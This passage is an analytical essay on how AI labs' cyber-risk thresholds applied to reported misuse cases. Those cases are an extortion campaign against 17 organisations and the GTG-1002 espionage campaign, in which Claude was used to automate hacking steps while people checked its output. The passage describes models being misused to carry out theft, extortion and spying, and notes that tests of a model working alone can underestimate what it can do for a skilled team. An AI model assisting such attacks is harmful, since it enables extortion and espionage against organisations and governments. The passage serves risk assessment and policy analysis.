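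### Attacks without a threshold

When these attacks took place, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rated their models below their cyber thresholds, and Anthropic had no such threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds to catch severe harm, and the reported cases fell far short of that. If all 17 organisations in the August case had paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million. NotPetya did more than a thousand times as much damage, and even that was well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The cost of the spying is harder to estimate, but Anthropic reported no deaths or physical destruction.

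GTG-1002 is harder to judge by capability than by damage. OpenAI's High level includes automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and the campaign's confirmed victims included major technology companies and government agencies. But Claude was unreliable, and people had to approve the important steps. Less than a week after Anthropic published its account, OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, partly because the model was not consistent enough. The spies, however, had dealt with Claude's inconsistency by checking its work. Tests of a model working alone can therefore underestimate what it can do for a skilled team.

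The cases also seem to fit the informal "ASL-3" level for cyber that Anthropic had described in May, since Claude substantially helped an unskilled ransomware seller and let state hackers work at larger scale. Anthropic had attached no safeguards to that level. It banned accounts and improved its detection of cyber misuse after each case, whereas its ASL-3 protections for biology came before any public case of misuse.

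The reports support the claim that cyber misuse had become the more immediate danger if the harm is theft, extortion or spying. They don't show that models were closer to causing a catastrophe through hacking than through biology.
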